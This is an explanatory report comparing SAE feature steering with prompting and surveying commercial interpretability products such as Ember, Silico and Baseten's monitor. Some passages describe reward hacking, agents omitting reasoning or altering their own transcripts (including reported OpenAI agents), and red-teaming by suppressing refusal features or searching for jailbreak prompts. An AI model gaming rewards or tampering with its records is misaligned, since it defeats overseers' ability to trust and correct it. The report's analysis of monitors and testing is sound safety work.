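In most published comparisons, a well-written instruction controls a model better than SAE steering. Steering can change a behavior more than a brief prompt can, but it tends to make answers less coherent and less accurate. The clearest results in steering's favor come from a narrow task for which a researcher built steering vectors from thousands of examples.

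### The case for steering

Goodfire's argument for steering was that prompts work indirectly. A developer who writes "be concise" is trying to activate certain features inside the model. They may spend hours rewording the instruction, and each change can break something that worked before. Steering lets the developer set those features directly.

Goodfire also claims that steering gives continuous control, on the grounds that a feature can take any value while a prompt either requests conciseness or doesn't. The company illustrated this with a chart of average response length at different steering strengths, but the chart doesn't show whether the shorter answers left out something the user needed. A prompt can also specify a length, such as 50 or 200 words, so a fair test would compare how closely each method hits a target length.

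Goodfire called steering "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning". This is accurate for a customer who finds a suitable feature, because the vendor has already trained the SAE and labeled its features. Goodfire also says that changing a feature is as easy as testing a new prompt, which would make steering no faster than prompting.

The most ambitious claim is that steering can do things prompts can't, such as adding 20% more balloons to a picture. The proof by Mishra and colleagues makes this plausible, but it doesn't show that the resulting answer or picture is better.

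Goodfire expected developers to write a careful system prompt and add steering where the prompt fell short. A good test should therefore also test steering and prompting together.

### Auto Steer against a simple prompt

Sprejer and colleagues ran such a test on Auto Steer, Goodfire's tool for turning a short description into a set of feature edits. They chose 14 behaviors, including being funny, concise, empathetic, technical, and misleading, and had the models show each one while answering 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They picked three questions at random from each of 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to law. The models had to write out their reasoning before answering, which gave the researchers text to grade.

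Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answered every question under four conditions: no requested behavior, the behavior described in the prompt, Auto Steer, and both the prompt description and Auto Steer. Each model produced 9,576 answers.

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, graded the answers for coherence and for the requested behavior, both out of 5. It had first broken each behavior down into weighted criteria. For "be emotional and empathetic", for example, these were emotional expression, understanding of the user's feelings and a supportive tone. The table shows the average scores:

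| | No request | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: behavior | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B: coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B: accuracy | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| 70B: behavior | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B: coherence | 4.94 | 4.94 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B: accuracy | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |

Auto Steer changed behavior more than the prompt did on both models, but compared with prompting, it lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the 8B model and 13.5 on the 70B model. Using both methods changed behavior the most on the 8B model but less than Auto Steer alone on the 70B model, so it is unclear whether the effects add together.

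The prompt may look harmless partly because it had so little effect. On the 70B model, it raised the behavior score by only 0.02 compared with no request. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting gives the best overall balance, and it clearly did the least damage. But the study doesn't show how well a more forceful prompt would have done. Louapre's one-paragraph system prompt had a large effect on the same small Llama model.

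Results also differed widely between behaviors, which the averages don't show. The models scored 4.9 for being professional without being asked, because exam questions already call for formal writing. Auto Steer could add little in such cases and also did less harm. When it made the 8B model concise, accuracy was 60.8%.

Behaviors that rarely appear in exam answers changed the most. Humor scored 1.0 when it wasn't requested, and Auto Steer typically raised humorous, emotional and motivational behavior to between 4 and 5. But the 8B model got only 32.2% of questions right when steered to be humorous, with a coherence score of 1.4. Steering it to be "educational and accessible" reduced its accuracy to 24.7%, about the same as random guessing among four options. The 70B model got 62.0% right when steered the same way, but only 36.3% when steered to be motivational.

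Sprejer and colleagues believe that steering disrupts the model's reasoning as well as its writing. Answers with a coherence score near 1 were right only 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for those scoring 5. However, the correlation between coherence and accuracy across individual answers was moderate, at about 0.3. The researchers counted a response as wrong if it didn't give an answer in the required format, which happened mostly in incoherent responses. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from garbled answers rather than bad reasoning.

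The study's main limitation is that it tested Auto Steer only at its default strength. New customers would get this setting, but a lower one might have preserved more accuracy. The researchers suggest that the default may also explain why the smaller model's performance fell more. They tested only one steering tool, one benchmark and one family of models, and they didn't check the grades against human judgments.

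Many of the behaviors also clash with the task. The researchers defend this by noting that real products make similar demands, such as empathy in a medical answer. That is fair for a medical assistant, but a company building a funny companion chatbot may not care much how well it does algebra.

### The usable range and off-target effects

In Anthropic's earlier study, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues steered 29 Claude 3 Sonnet features related to social bias and political views. They varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that range.

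The same range worked for all 29 features the team studied. If that held more widely, a vendor could set limits in advance instead of testing every feature. But there are millions of features, and the team measured damage with multiple-choice questions, which can miss problems in longer answers.

Steering within this range often had the expected effect. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%, while a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47%. But the anti-abortion feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration feature increased them by only 3.9%.

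Turning up another feature, which was active on discussions of gender bias, raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Someone who relied on the feature's label might have turned it up to make the model fairer.

A feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" gave better results. At a strength of 5, it reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without making the model less accurate on BBQ, the benchmark that measured the bias. It reduced the overall bias score by only about 3%.

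Prompting can also have off-target effects. In a small preliminary comparison, the team found that prompts about abortion and immigration had off-target effects comparable to those of steering. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) reached similar conclusions about the drawbacks of steering in a study of refusals.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on a much larger set of behaviors. The researchers took 500 concepts from lists of SAE features for each of two layers in two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The goal was to get the model to work a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths, used half of the instructions to choose the best one and reported results on the other half.

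A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on the three measures that Louapre also used: concept (c), instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with grades of 2, 1 and 1 gets 1.2. An answer with a zero on any measure gets zero. The table shows average scores for some of the methods:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | All tests |
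|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

An answer that avoids a zero on all three measures scores at least 1, so the SAE average of 0.165 means that at least five in six answers scored zero on at least one measure.

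The prompts in this test were fairly strong, because a language model wrote a detailed one for each concept. The larger model followed these prompts much better than the smaller one, while the SAE scores were nearly the same for both. With every steering method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

The test was harder on SAEs in one respect, because their feature labels came from Neuronpedia's automated pipeline, which often describes individual words rather than broader ideas. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for at least part of the poor result. When they instead used the feature that best detected each concept in labeled text, the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157, so a feature that detects a concept well may still be bad at producing it.

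The ReFT-r1 result suggests that steering falls short of prompting more because of how the direction is chosen than because it edits activations. Wu and colleagues trained each ReFT-r1 vector on 144 examples, both to detect a concept and to make the model produce it. On the smaller model, ReFT-r1 came fairly close to prompting in performance.

### Choosing better features

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, examined how much better SAEs could do with better labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic. If a feature was active on most posts tagged "baseball" and on few others, they labeled it "baseball". They kept the best-matching features and chose a separate steering strength for each.

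On several forums, the relabeled features scored about as well on the AxBench test as LoRA, which had scored around 0.6 on the same model. That is more than three times the original SAE score. Prompting still scored higher, and its score also improved with the simpler labels. Steering scored nearly as high as prompting on including the concept, so most of the remaining gap came from fluency and following instructions.

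The result shows what good features can achieve, but not how often a customer will find one, because Jørgensen and Hansen started with the features that best matched a topic. A customer starts with a topic and has to hope that the SAE has a good feature for it. The researchers describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research, where steering a feature can confirm that its label is right.

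Even a good label can mislead someone who tests a feature at only one strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes "mode switches", in which a feature's effect fades or changes at a certain strength although the text remains coherent. It proposes testing a range of strengths, for single features and for groups, and comparing the results with a push in a random direction. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the feature caused a change or whether any push of that size would have.

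*Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes a way to predict, from the SAE's weights and before any steering, how strongly a feature must be steered to take effect. The prediction depends on how close the feature's direction is to those of other features. In the paper's refusal example, a feature with many close neighbors takes effect at a much lower strength than a relatively isolated one. A service could use this to choose better defaults. But steering a feature with many close neighbors also affects those neighbors, so a low required strength doesn't guarantee fewer off-target effects.

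Many steering methods choose the features whose activity differs most between examples with and without a behavior. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding features with similar directions improves steering. Louapre gained little from combining several Eiffel Tower features, so the benefit may depend on the task and on which features are added.

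Steering every token may also be unnecessary. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) builds a direction from a few features that are more active in text showing the behavior than in neutral text, then applies it only at selected tokens. This is closer to the uneven effect that Heyman and Vandeputte observed in prompts. Leaving most tokens unsteered should also damage fluency less.

### Larger models

Perhaps the most favorable evidence for steering comes from research that doesn't use SAEs. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, describe a method that can learn a concept from as few as 64 labeled prompts. At each layer, they train a predictor f to tell from an activation x whether the concept is present. They then compute:

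M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Here n is the number of examples, and the gradient ∇f(xᵢ) is the direction in which a small change to the ith activation would affect the prediction most. M combines these directions across all the examples. Its top eigenvector, the direction that accounts for more of their combined effect than any other, is the concept vector for that layer. To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of each layer's concept vector to that layer's activations.

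Unlike in the SAE methods above, the researchers train the vector for a concept they have chosen, and they intervene throughout the model instead of at one layer. They steered models toward particular human languages, programming languages and Shakespearean English. They could also combine concepts by adding their vectors.

*Science* published the team's expanded work in 2026. The researchers report that steering can improve a model's capabilities beyond what standard prompting achieves. They also observed that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", according to UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements*. They couldn't test closed models such as Claude.

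If this holds widely, steering won't necessarily become harder as models improve. But it still may not overtake prompting, because larger models also tend to follow instructions better. In AxBench, prompting scored about 50% higher on the larger of the two Gemma models than on the smaller one.

The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, however, reports a small experiment in which steering worked less well on larger models. Its author made a vector from the difference between "owl" and "hawk" and used it to try to make Gemma 3 models describe the caracara, a kind of falcon, as an owl. At some steering strengths, the smaller models called it an owl and could still write usable code. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two more factual questions, tried on the three smallest models, showed the same trend.

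The two findings may be compatible. The forum experiment used the simplest kind of vector to try to override a fact the model had learned, and larger models may store such facts more redundantly. Beaglehole and colleagues trained their vectors and steered mostly toward topics, languages and styles. A larger model may therefore help a customer who wants a different tone, but make steering harder for one who wants the model to contradict what it has learned.

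### Where steering has a measured advantage

In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, SAE steering beat a prompt on most parts of a narrow task. The model had to write one of seven types of question, such as asking about causes or alternatives, to deepen a discussion of a given topic. Either the prompt specified the type, or the prompt left it out and a steering vector supplied it. Another language model then judged which type each question was.

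The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B wrote the right type of question when steered at layer 31:

| Type of question | Prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 97.5% | 80.0% |
| Causes | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| Scope | 25.5% | 92.5% |
| Consequences | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| Implementation | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| Evidence | 91.0% | 99.5% |
| Alternatives | 91.0% | 94.0% |

Steering did better than prompting on five of the seven question types. These figures include only settings that scored at least 4.9 out of 5 for fluency and format, so steering does not have to cause the damage that Auto Steer did. Results were more mixed on Llama 3.1 8B, where the prompt was far better for questions about causes (85.5% against 44.0%) but steering was better for questions about evidence.

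The comparison is somewhat biased toward steering because, for each type of question, the table reports steering's best result from 34 combinations of strength and another setting, while the prompt got no comparable search. About three-quarters of the difference in the average score comes from questions about scope, where a clearer prompt might have helped. Steering also required data. Each vector drew on at least 10,000 example questions of the right type, and the SAE for Llama needed 77 million activations.

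The evidence that steering beats prompting is therefore strongest when a developer wants one of a few well-defined kinds of output, has many examples of each and can tune the strength. The evidence is weaker for strong changes of tone. Auto Steer produced these better than a brief instruction did, but its default setting is usable only in products that can tolerate wrong or incoherent answers. In both AxBench and Louapre's experiment, prompting worked better than steering for adding a chosen topic to an otherwise normal answer.

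## What do customers use these products for?

Most customers that vendors name use interpretability products to read a model's activations, not to change them. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, detects personal data this way, and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, has looked for biological concepts inside a model of DNA. The clearest example of a customer using steering is Haize Labs, which tests AI models for weaknesses and used steering to provoke bad behavior. Nearly all these accounts come from the vendors, sometimes jointly with the customer.

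| Organization | Purpose | Reads or steers | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten | Detect personal data in messages to AI agents | Reads | Vendor and customer |
| Baseten's customers | Flag AI agents that misbehave | Reads | Vendor |
| Haize Labs | Provoke and find harmful behavior | Both | Vendor and an investment researcher |
| Apollo Research | Unknown | Unknown | Vendor names it as a user |
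| OpenAI | Find unexpected behavior during training | Reads | Vendor and customer |
| Arc Institute | Find biological concepts in a DNA model | Reads | Vendor and customer |
| Prima Mente | Find signs of Alzheimer's disease | Reads | Vendor |

### Detecting personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of customers' messages to its AI agents before the messages reached outside model providers. Its customers write in English and Japanese. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, written by staff from both companies, gives the most detailed account of any of these deployments.

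Training the detector on real messages would have meant using the data it was supposed to protect, so the team trained it on labeled messages that a language model had made up. Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's live data, so it couldn't check how closely the invented messages resembled real ones. The real messages varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal data.

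The detector uses a "sidecar", a small model that runs alongside the one that answers customers. In this case it was Llama 3.1 8B. For each token, the system takes the activation h at layer 12 and computes:

z = TopK(Wh)

label = c(z)

W is the SAE's encoder, which turns the activation h into 32,768 feature values. TopK keeps the largest of these and sets the rest to zero. The classifier c then labels the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. An ordinary probe skips the SAE and applies c directly to h. The sidecar doesn't need to write anything.

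The SAE probes found more of the personal data in Rakuten's real messages than the ordinary probes did, and their performance dropped much less between invented messages and real ones. This surprised Goodfire, because earlier studies had mostly found that SAE features make no better probes than raw activations. Goodfire suggests that its results may differ because its data shifted more between training and use, its SAE was smaller than most, and Llama's support for Japanese is weak. On English-only data, the SAE probes did not beat the ordinary ones, so a company with English-speaking customers may not need an SAE.

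The team also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on the same invented messages. It matched the SAE probes when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and did better when covering half of them was enough. Goodfire accepts that some companies should fine-tune a model instead, but argues that probes are easier to extend, because a company that already runs a sidecar can add a new probe at almost no cost and without affecting the existing ones.

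Goodfire's cost claims compare the probe with a different alternative, prompting a large language model to find the personal data and write out the result. The probe was about 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable performance. (Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a shorter account for prospective customers, gives the GPT-5 Mini figure as 15 times.) The saving comes from running a small model once over the text, without generating an answer.

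Prompting the small model wouldn't have worked, because when the team asked Llama 3.1 8B itself to find the personal data, its F1 score was 51%, compared with 96% for the probe. F1 combines the share of the personal data that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Llama's activations evidently contained information that was missing from its answers. The cost comparison leaves out DeBERTa, which is smaller than the sidecar and so presumably cheaper to run.

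Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, in what Goodfire calls the first known use of SAEs in a company's guardrails for a language model. According to the shorter account, the system protects customer information across 44 million active users. That is how many people use any Rakuten service in Japan each month, so it doesn't show how many write to the AI agents. Neither account reports how much personal data the filter has caught or missed since launch.

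### Monitoring AI agents

A probe can also look for bad behavior by the model itself. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. The podcast Latent Space, in an interview with two Goodfire employees, highlights probes that add almost no delay and safety filters that check individual tokens as a model runs.

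In October 2026, a monitoring product became available to customers of Baseten, a company that hosts AI models for other businesses. It builds on Goodfire's probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward for a task without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a coding agent might copy the answers to a test instead of writing a program that passes it.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) explains how the company found the signal. Goodfire gave models simple, artificial examples of code and subtracted one average activation from another, much as one would to make a steering vector. It then searched internet text for passages that strongly activated the resulting direction. One passage was about manufacturers designing processors to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image-processing system that hid information it would need later.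 Neither resembles the coding examples, which suggests that the direction represents something broader, such as gaming a measure.

Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that language models miss when they read an agent's written reasoning. This matters because agents can leave things out of that reasoning or tamper with the record. Goodfire says some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to alter their own transcripts.

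By the vendor's figures, the Baseten monitor caught 94% of bad sessions and flagged 8.7% of safe ones. Monitoring 1,500 sessions cost $51, compared with $233 for the alternative, presumably a language model reading each transcript.

These percentages don't tell a customer how many of the alarms will be real. That depends on p, the share of sessions that are bad:

share of alarms that are real = 0.94p / (0.94p + 0.087(1 − p))

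Suppose that a company runs 10,000 sessions and 1% of them are bad. The monitor catches 94 of the 100 bad sessions, but it also flags 8.7% of the 9,900 safe ones, which is about 861. Only about one alarm in ten is real. The table shows how this changes when bad sessions are more common:

| Share of sessions that are bad | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
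| 1% | 94 | 861 | 10% |
| 10% | 940 | 783 | 55% |
| 50% | 4,700 | 435 | 92% |

A company with few bad sessions would be unwise to stop every session the monitor flags, because that would interrupt about nine safe sessions for each bad one. It could instead have a language model check the flagged sessions. If the $233 covers such checks for 1,500 sessions, monitoring all 10,000 sessions and checking the 955 flagged ones would cost about $490, compared with about $1,550 for having the language model read all 10,000. Checking only the flagged sessions would still miss the six bad ones that the monitor didn't flag.

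The monitor may be more useful for finding problems in training and testing, where reward hacking seems to be much more common. Goodfire measured it in 50–96% of attempts by three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for agents. But Goodfire's description of reward hacking includes recognizing an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, as well as copying memorized solutions. If the first two count on their own, the figures include attempts in which the model didn't cheat. Customers' everyday sessions may also contain fewer opportunities to cheat than benchmarks do.

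### Testing models for weaknesses

Goodfire's *Our approach to safety* describes a collaboration in which Haize Labs used steering to probe models for vulnerabilities. Testers normally look for weaknesses by writing jailbreak prompts. With steering, they can turn up a feature connected with harmful behavior, or turn down one connected with refusing, and see what the model does.

Steering can show that a model is capable of harmful behavior it normally avoids, but not that a user could bring that behavior about. Mishra and colleagues proved that steering produces activations that prompts almost surely can't reproduce exactly. A developer who fixed every failure found by steering might therefore spend time on some that no user would encounter.

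Contrary Research describes a second method that avoids this problem. The testers first find the features connected with harmful behavior. They then have a program search for prompts that increase the behavior, using those features as a guide:

x* = argmax f(x)

Here f(x) is how strongly a prompt x activates a harmful feature, and x* is the prompt that activates it most. This simplified version omits other requirements, such as that the prompt make sense. Testers can use the feature's activation to compare how close two refused prompts came to working. They need a model whose activations they can read to run the search, but the resulting prompt is ordinary text, so they can try it on a closed model.

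Both methods need harmful features, which Goodfire filtered out of Ember's public version, but safety researchers could apply to study them.

It is hard to say how well any of this worked. Contrary Research reports that Rakuten, Haize Labs and Apollo Research saw benefits such as higher scores on safety benchmarks, faster audits for personal data and new scientific insights, but it doesn't say which partner got which benefit or how large the benefits were. Contrary Research also makes mistakes in its profile. It dates the three partnerships to before 2024, although Goodfire was founded in June 2024, and says the partners used Ember to interpret proprietary models, although Ember supported only two Llama models at launch.

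Even less is public about how Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, used Ember. Goodfire named Apollo as an early user and thanked it for feedback when launching the product. So Apollo tried Ember, but may not have used it to steer a model or come to rely on it.

OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire is better documented, though it has yet to produce published results. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would let outside experts examine its internal models and systems over an extended period. Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce are taking part. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and read signals from its models during training, looking for known risks and unexpected behavior that other monitoring may miss.

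The findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire says it will publish some of them over time. OpenAI will therefore learn much more than the public about how well the methods work. The arrangement gives Goodfire access to activations that customers can't get through OpenAI's ordinary API.

### Learning science from models

Some scientific models make good predictions from data that people can't easily read. Interpretability can help people find out what those models have learned. The best-known commercial example is Goodfire's work with the Arc Institute on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life.

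Evo 2 processes DNA much as a language model processes text. Contrary Research reports that Goodfire trained an SAE on the activations at layer 26 and compared its features with known features of genomes. Some were active at the boundaries between exons and introns, the parts of a gene that cells keep and remove, respectively, when preparing the instructions for a protein. Others marked the places where proteins attach to DNA to control a gene, or stretches of viral DNA within bacterial genomes. The model had learned these concepts without anyone labeling them, and most of the features the team examined matched their concepts well, as measured by F1.

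The comparison with known biology gives this work firmer support than most feature labels have. When Claude grades whether a passage matches the label "Golden Gate Bridge", one language model is checking another. Biologists have used other methods to establish where many exons begin and end, so they can check an exon label against independent evidence. Goodfire says *Nature* published the results, which means they also passed the journal's review.

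Arc co-founder Patrick Hsu goes further in SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), saying that Goodfire's tools helped Arc extract "novel biological concepts" from Evo 2 and that these are speeding up its research. Biologists already knew about everything in the examples above. Finding known concepts shows that the method works, but a feature that matches nothing known could be a discovery or a quirk of the model, and researchers would need further experiments to find out which. Hsu was also speaking as a partner in an announcement of Goodfire's funding.

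Goodfire's main claim to a new discovery comes from its work with Prima Mente, which built a model of epigenetic data, the chemical changes that affect how cells use their DNA without altering its sequence. Goodfire says that by examining the model, it identified a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, measurable signs that could help doctors detect it. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model adaptable to many tasks. Goodfire's website makes the same claim in nearly identical words, so the two sources aren't independent. To be useful, the biomarkers would also have to work in patients whose data weren't used to find them.

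Goodfire lists the Mayo Clinic as another scientific partner and says it has studied a model trained on ultrasound videos of the heart, to see which features reflected real clinical understanding of anatomy and motion. Goodfire has also used Evo 2's activations to predict whether and how genetic variants cause disease. In each of these projects, the scientists wanted to know what a model had learned. Steering could help them test whether a feature affects the model's predictions, but they weren't trying to change those predictions.

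### Studying language models

Researchers who study language models often use these services mainly for steering, because it lets them test whether a feature affects behavior. Ember let them do this with a 70-billion-parameter model without running it themselves.

Contrary Research reports that more than 200 researchers in 15 countries used Goodfire's API at a hackathon in November 2024, a month before Ember's launch. They worked on detecting attacks, making models unlearn hazardous behavior and building prototypes of safety features. This is the largest known group to have used the service, although their hackathon projects don't show that any of them kept using it.

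Researchers later used these products in academic studies. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer itself, with the disappointing results described in the previous section. Berg and colleagues (2025) used Ember to study what language models report about their own experience. As with Conscious Llama, steering can't establish whether such reports are true.

Other hosting companies have begun to publish research of this kind. Fireworks AI, which sells access to open-weight models, applied Anthropic's Jacobian Lens to Kimi K3. The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write later. In one test, Fireworks asked Kimi to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on either arithmetic or citrus fruits. Kimi wrote the same sentence both times, but the lens showed words such as "seven" in the arithmetic case and "lemon" in the citrus case.

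Across ten such examples, the lens found at least one word from each of the 20 lists of expected words. That isn't very impressive by itself, because Fireworks had used Kimi's results to choose the lists. Better evidence is that 19 of the same 20 lists also worked on a different model, Qwen3.5-9B. Preparing the lens for Kimi took 592 hours of graphics processor time. The post invites readers to use Fireworks to run and train both models but names no customer that uses the lens.

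### Steering in customers' products

Named companies that have steered a model in a product their own customers use are much harder to find. Vendors have published plenty of examples but built most of them themselves. In one, Goodfire turned down features for celebrities so that a model would stop giving out information about real people. According to Contrary Research, the steered model described Brad Pitt as "a very interesting character" and left out the details of his life and fame. The information is still in the model's weights and returns when the developer undoes the edit, although Contrary Research describes the edit as removing knowledge. A company using this method to protect people's privacy would have to check that other questions didn't bring out the information.

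Goodfire's suggestion that an agent offer angry customers bigger discounts was also only a product idea. Reticular AI, a startup that works on protein models, has used steering to change how much of a predicted protein structure is exposed to the surrounding liquid without changing the protein's sequence. This could interest drug developers, but it is also a vendor demonstration.

Even many of Ember's example applications only read activations. Goodfire used three features, including one for business expansion, to classify the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy. Another example collected sarcastic tweets by adding up the values of several sarcasm features. A third switched to a longer system prompt when a feature indicated that the user wanted code.

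One reason for this pattern may be that companies can read activations in more situations than they can steer. A company that uses a closed model can't steer it, but can still run a sidecar on the same text, as Rakuten did. The sidecar also can't make the main model's answers incoherent. A company can count the sidecar's mistakes, which are missed cases and false alarms, by testing it on labeled examples. Measuring whether steering has made a chatbot's answers subtly worse is harder, and a developer who only wants a different tone can often get it with a prompt.

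The public record could still understate how much steering customers do. Goodfire hasn't published what share of Ember users' requests went to steering models rather than inspecting them. Contrary Research reports that Ember supports internal evaluations at several leading AI developers, but doesn't name them or explain how they use it. A company that used Ember to make its chatbot friendlier would have had little reason to announce it, whereas Rakuten and Goodfire both benefited from publicizing a system that protects personal data.

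## Why are vendors moving from steering finished models to shaping training?

Steering corrects a finished model every time it runs, whereas training changes the model's default behavior. Goodfire now argues that interpretability is most useful during training, when a developer can use readings of a model's activations to influence what it learns. Goodfire is the best-documented example, although Guide Labs also builds concepts into its models during training. Goodfire's experiments on fairly small models suggest that the approach can reduce cheating and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Critics worry that training models this way will also ruin the probes developers need to check what a model is doing.

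### Intentional design

Goodfire calls its approach "intentional design", a phrase it was already using in a July 2025 essay that discussed a sycophantic version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was off before the release, and the essay suggested that interpretability tools could have helped them find the cause. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, made the full argument in the essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* in February 2026, the month Goodfire deprecated Ember.

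McGrath describes ordinary training as guess-and-check. Developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and train again. They find out what the model learned only after paying for the training run, and their evaluations may miss something.

Part of the problem is that any text teaches several things at once. McGrath's example is a math solution written in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at math but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. Training on the same text also unintentionally strengthens features for encouraging language and for transitions beginning with "So".

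To see what a text would teach, Goodfire calculates a score for each SAE feature:

aᵢ = average over tokens of fᵢ (dᵢ · g)

Here fᵢ is the feature's value at a token and dᵢ is its direction. The gradient g measures how small changes to the activation would affect the model's error. A feature gets a large score, positive or negative, if it is active and if moving the activation along its direction would affect the error. Because the features have labels, a developer could write "stop talking like a pirate" and have software find the pirate features in the list.

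Blocking them is harder. McGrath writes that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns the same thing another way. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that avoid "fighting backprop", the process that calculates how to change the weights. McGrath cites positive preventative steering as one inspiration. It turns an unwanted concept up during training, which reduces how much training pushes the weights in that direction. This is still steering, but the developer removes the steering vector after training, so the customer gets an ordinary model.

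Shaping training could avoid some of the problems that made steering perform worse than prompting. A steering vector usually pushes every answer the same way, while training can teach a model when a behavior is appropriate. The finished model also runs on standard software at the usual cost. But training is harder to undo than steering, because the customer has to restore a saved copy of the old weights.

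McGrath's long-term goal is for developers to specify complex behaviors and have training reliably add or remove them. For example, he imagines a language model using a written set of principles to decide what another model should learn from each training example. He acknowledges that current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviors. He expects most of the early benefit to come in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The customers are companies that train or fine-tune models, rather than developers who just want a chatbot with a different tone.

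### Silico

Silico is Goodfire's product for those companies. MIT Technology Review's *This startup’s new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* (2026) reported its release on April 30, when customers had to request early access. Goodfire had launched it more widely by August, at $1,000 per seat per month for businesses, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam.

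The main component is an AI agent that plans experiments on a customer's model, runs them and reports the results. Silico began as an internal tool, and it includes the visualization and validation methods Goodfire's researchers use, as well as software for managing clusters of graphics processors. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, the product page, lists several uses:

- breaking a model into features to see whether its predictions depend on real understanding or on accidents in the training data
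- checking for faults such as undertraining
- tracing bad behavior to its cause
- changing the training data, the objective or the model's architecture to fix a problem

Goodfire has also worked on predictive data debugging, which identifies the concepts that training on a dataset is likely to affect. A customer could use it to find the pirate problem before paying for the training run.

These are research tools, though the page's title promises more. A programmer usually knows what changing a line of code will do, but someone using Silico gets evidence about what is wrong with a model and then has to train it again to find out whether a fix works. McGrath's own essay calls it a misconception that Goodfire wants to write neural networks by hand. The product page claims that the internals that make a model interpretable also make it more capable, but it gives no figures for how often the agent's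 diagnoses are right or how much customers' models improve.

A vendor might prefer this business because of the price. A Silico seat costs $12,000 a year, or $1,000 a month. At Ember's later price of $1.90 per million tokens, a customer would have had to process about 526 million tokens a month on the larger Llama model to spend as much. Silico is still much cheaper than hiring Goodfire's engineers for a research project, which The Cognitive Revolution says can easily cost seven figures, but the customer's own staff have to judge the agent's results.

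### Putting a probe in the reward

Goodfire's main published method for shaping training relies on reinforcement learning. A model attempts tasks, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. Adding a probe works as follows:

1. The developer collects examples with and without an unwanted behavior and trains a probe to tell them apart from a model's activations.
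2. The model being trained makes several attempts at each task.
3. The probe scores each attempt for the unwanted behavior.
4. The system subtracts that score from the reward for the task.
5. Training updates the weights to favor the attempts with the highest remaining reward, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

The adjusted reward is:

r′ = r − λs

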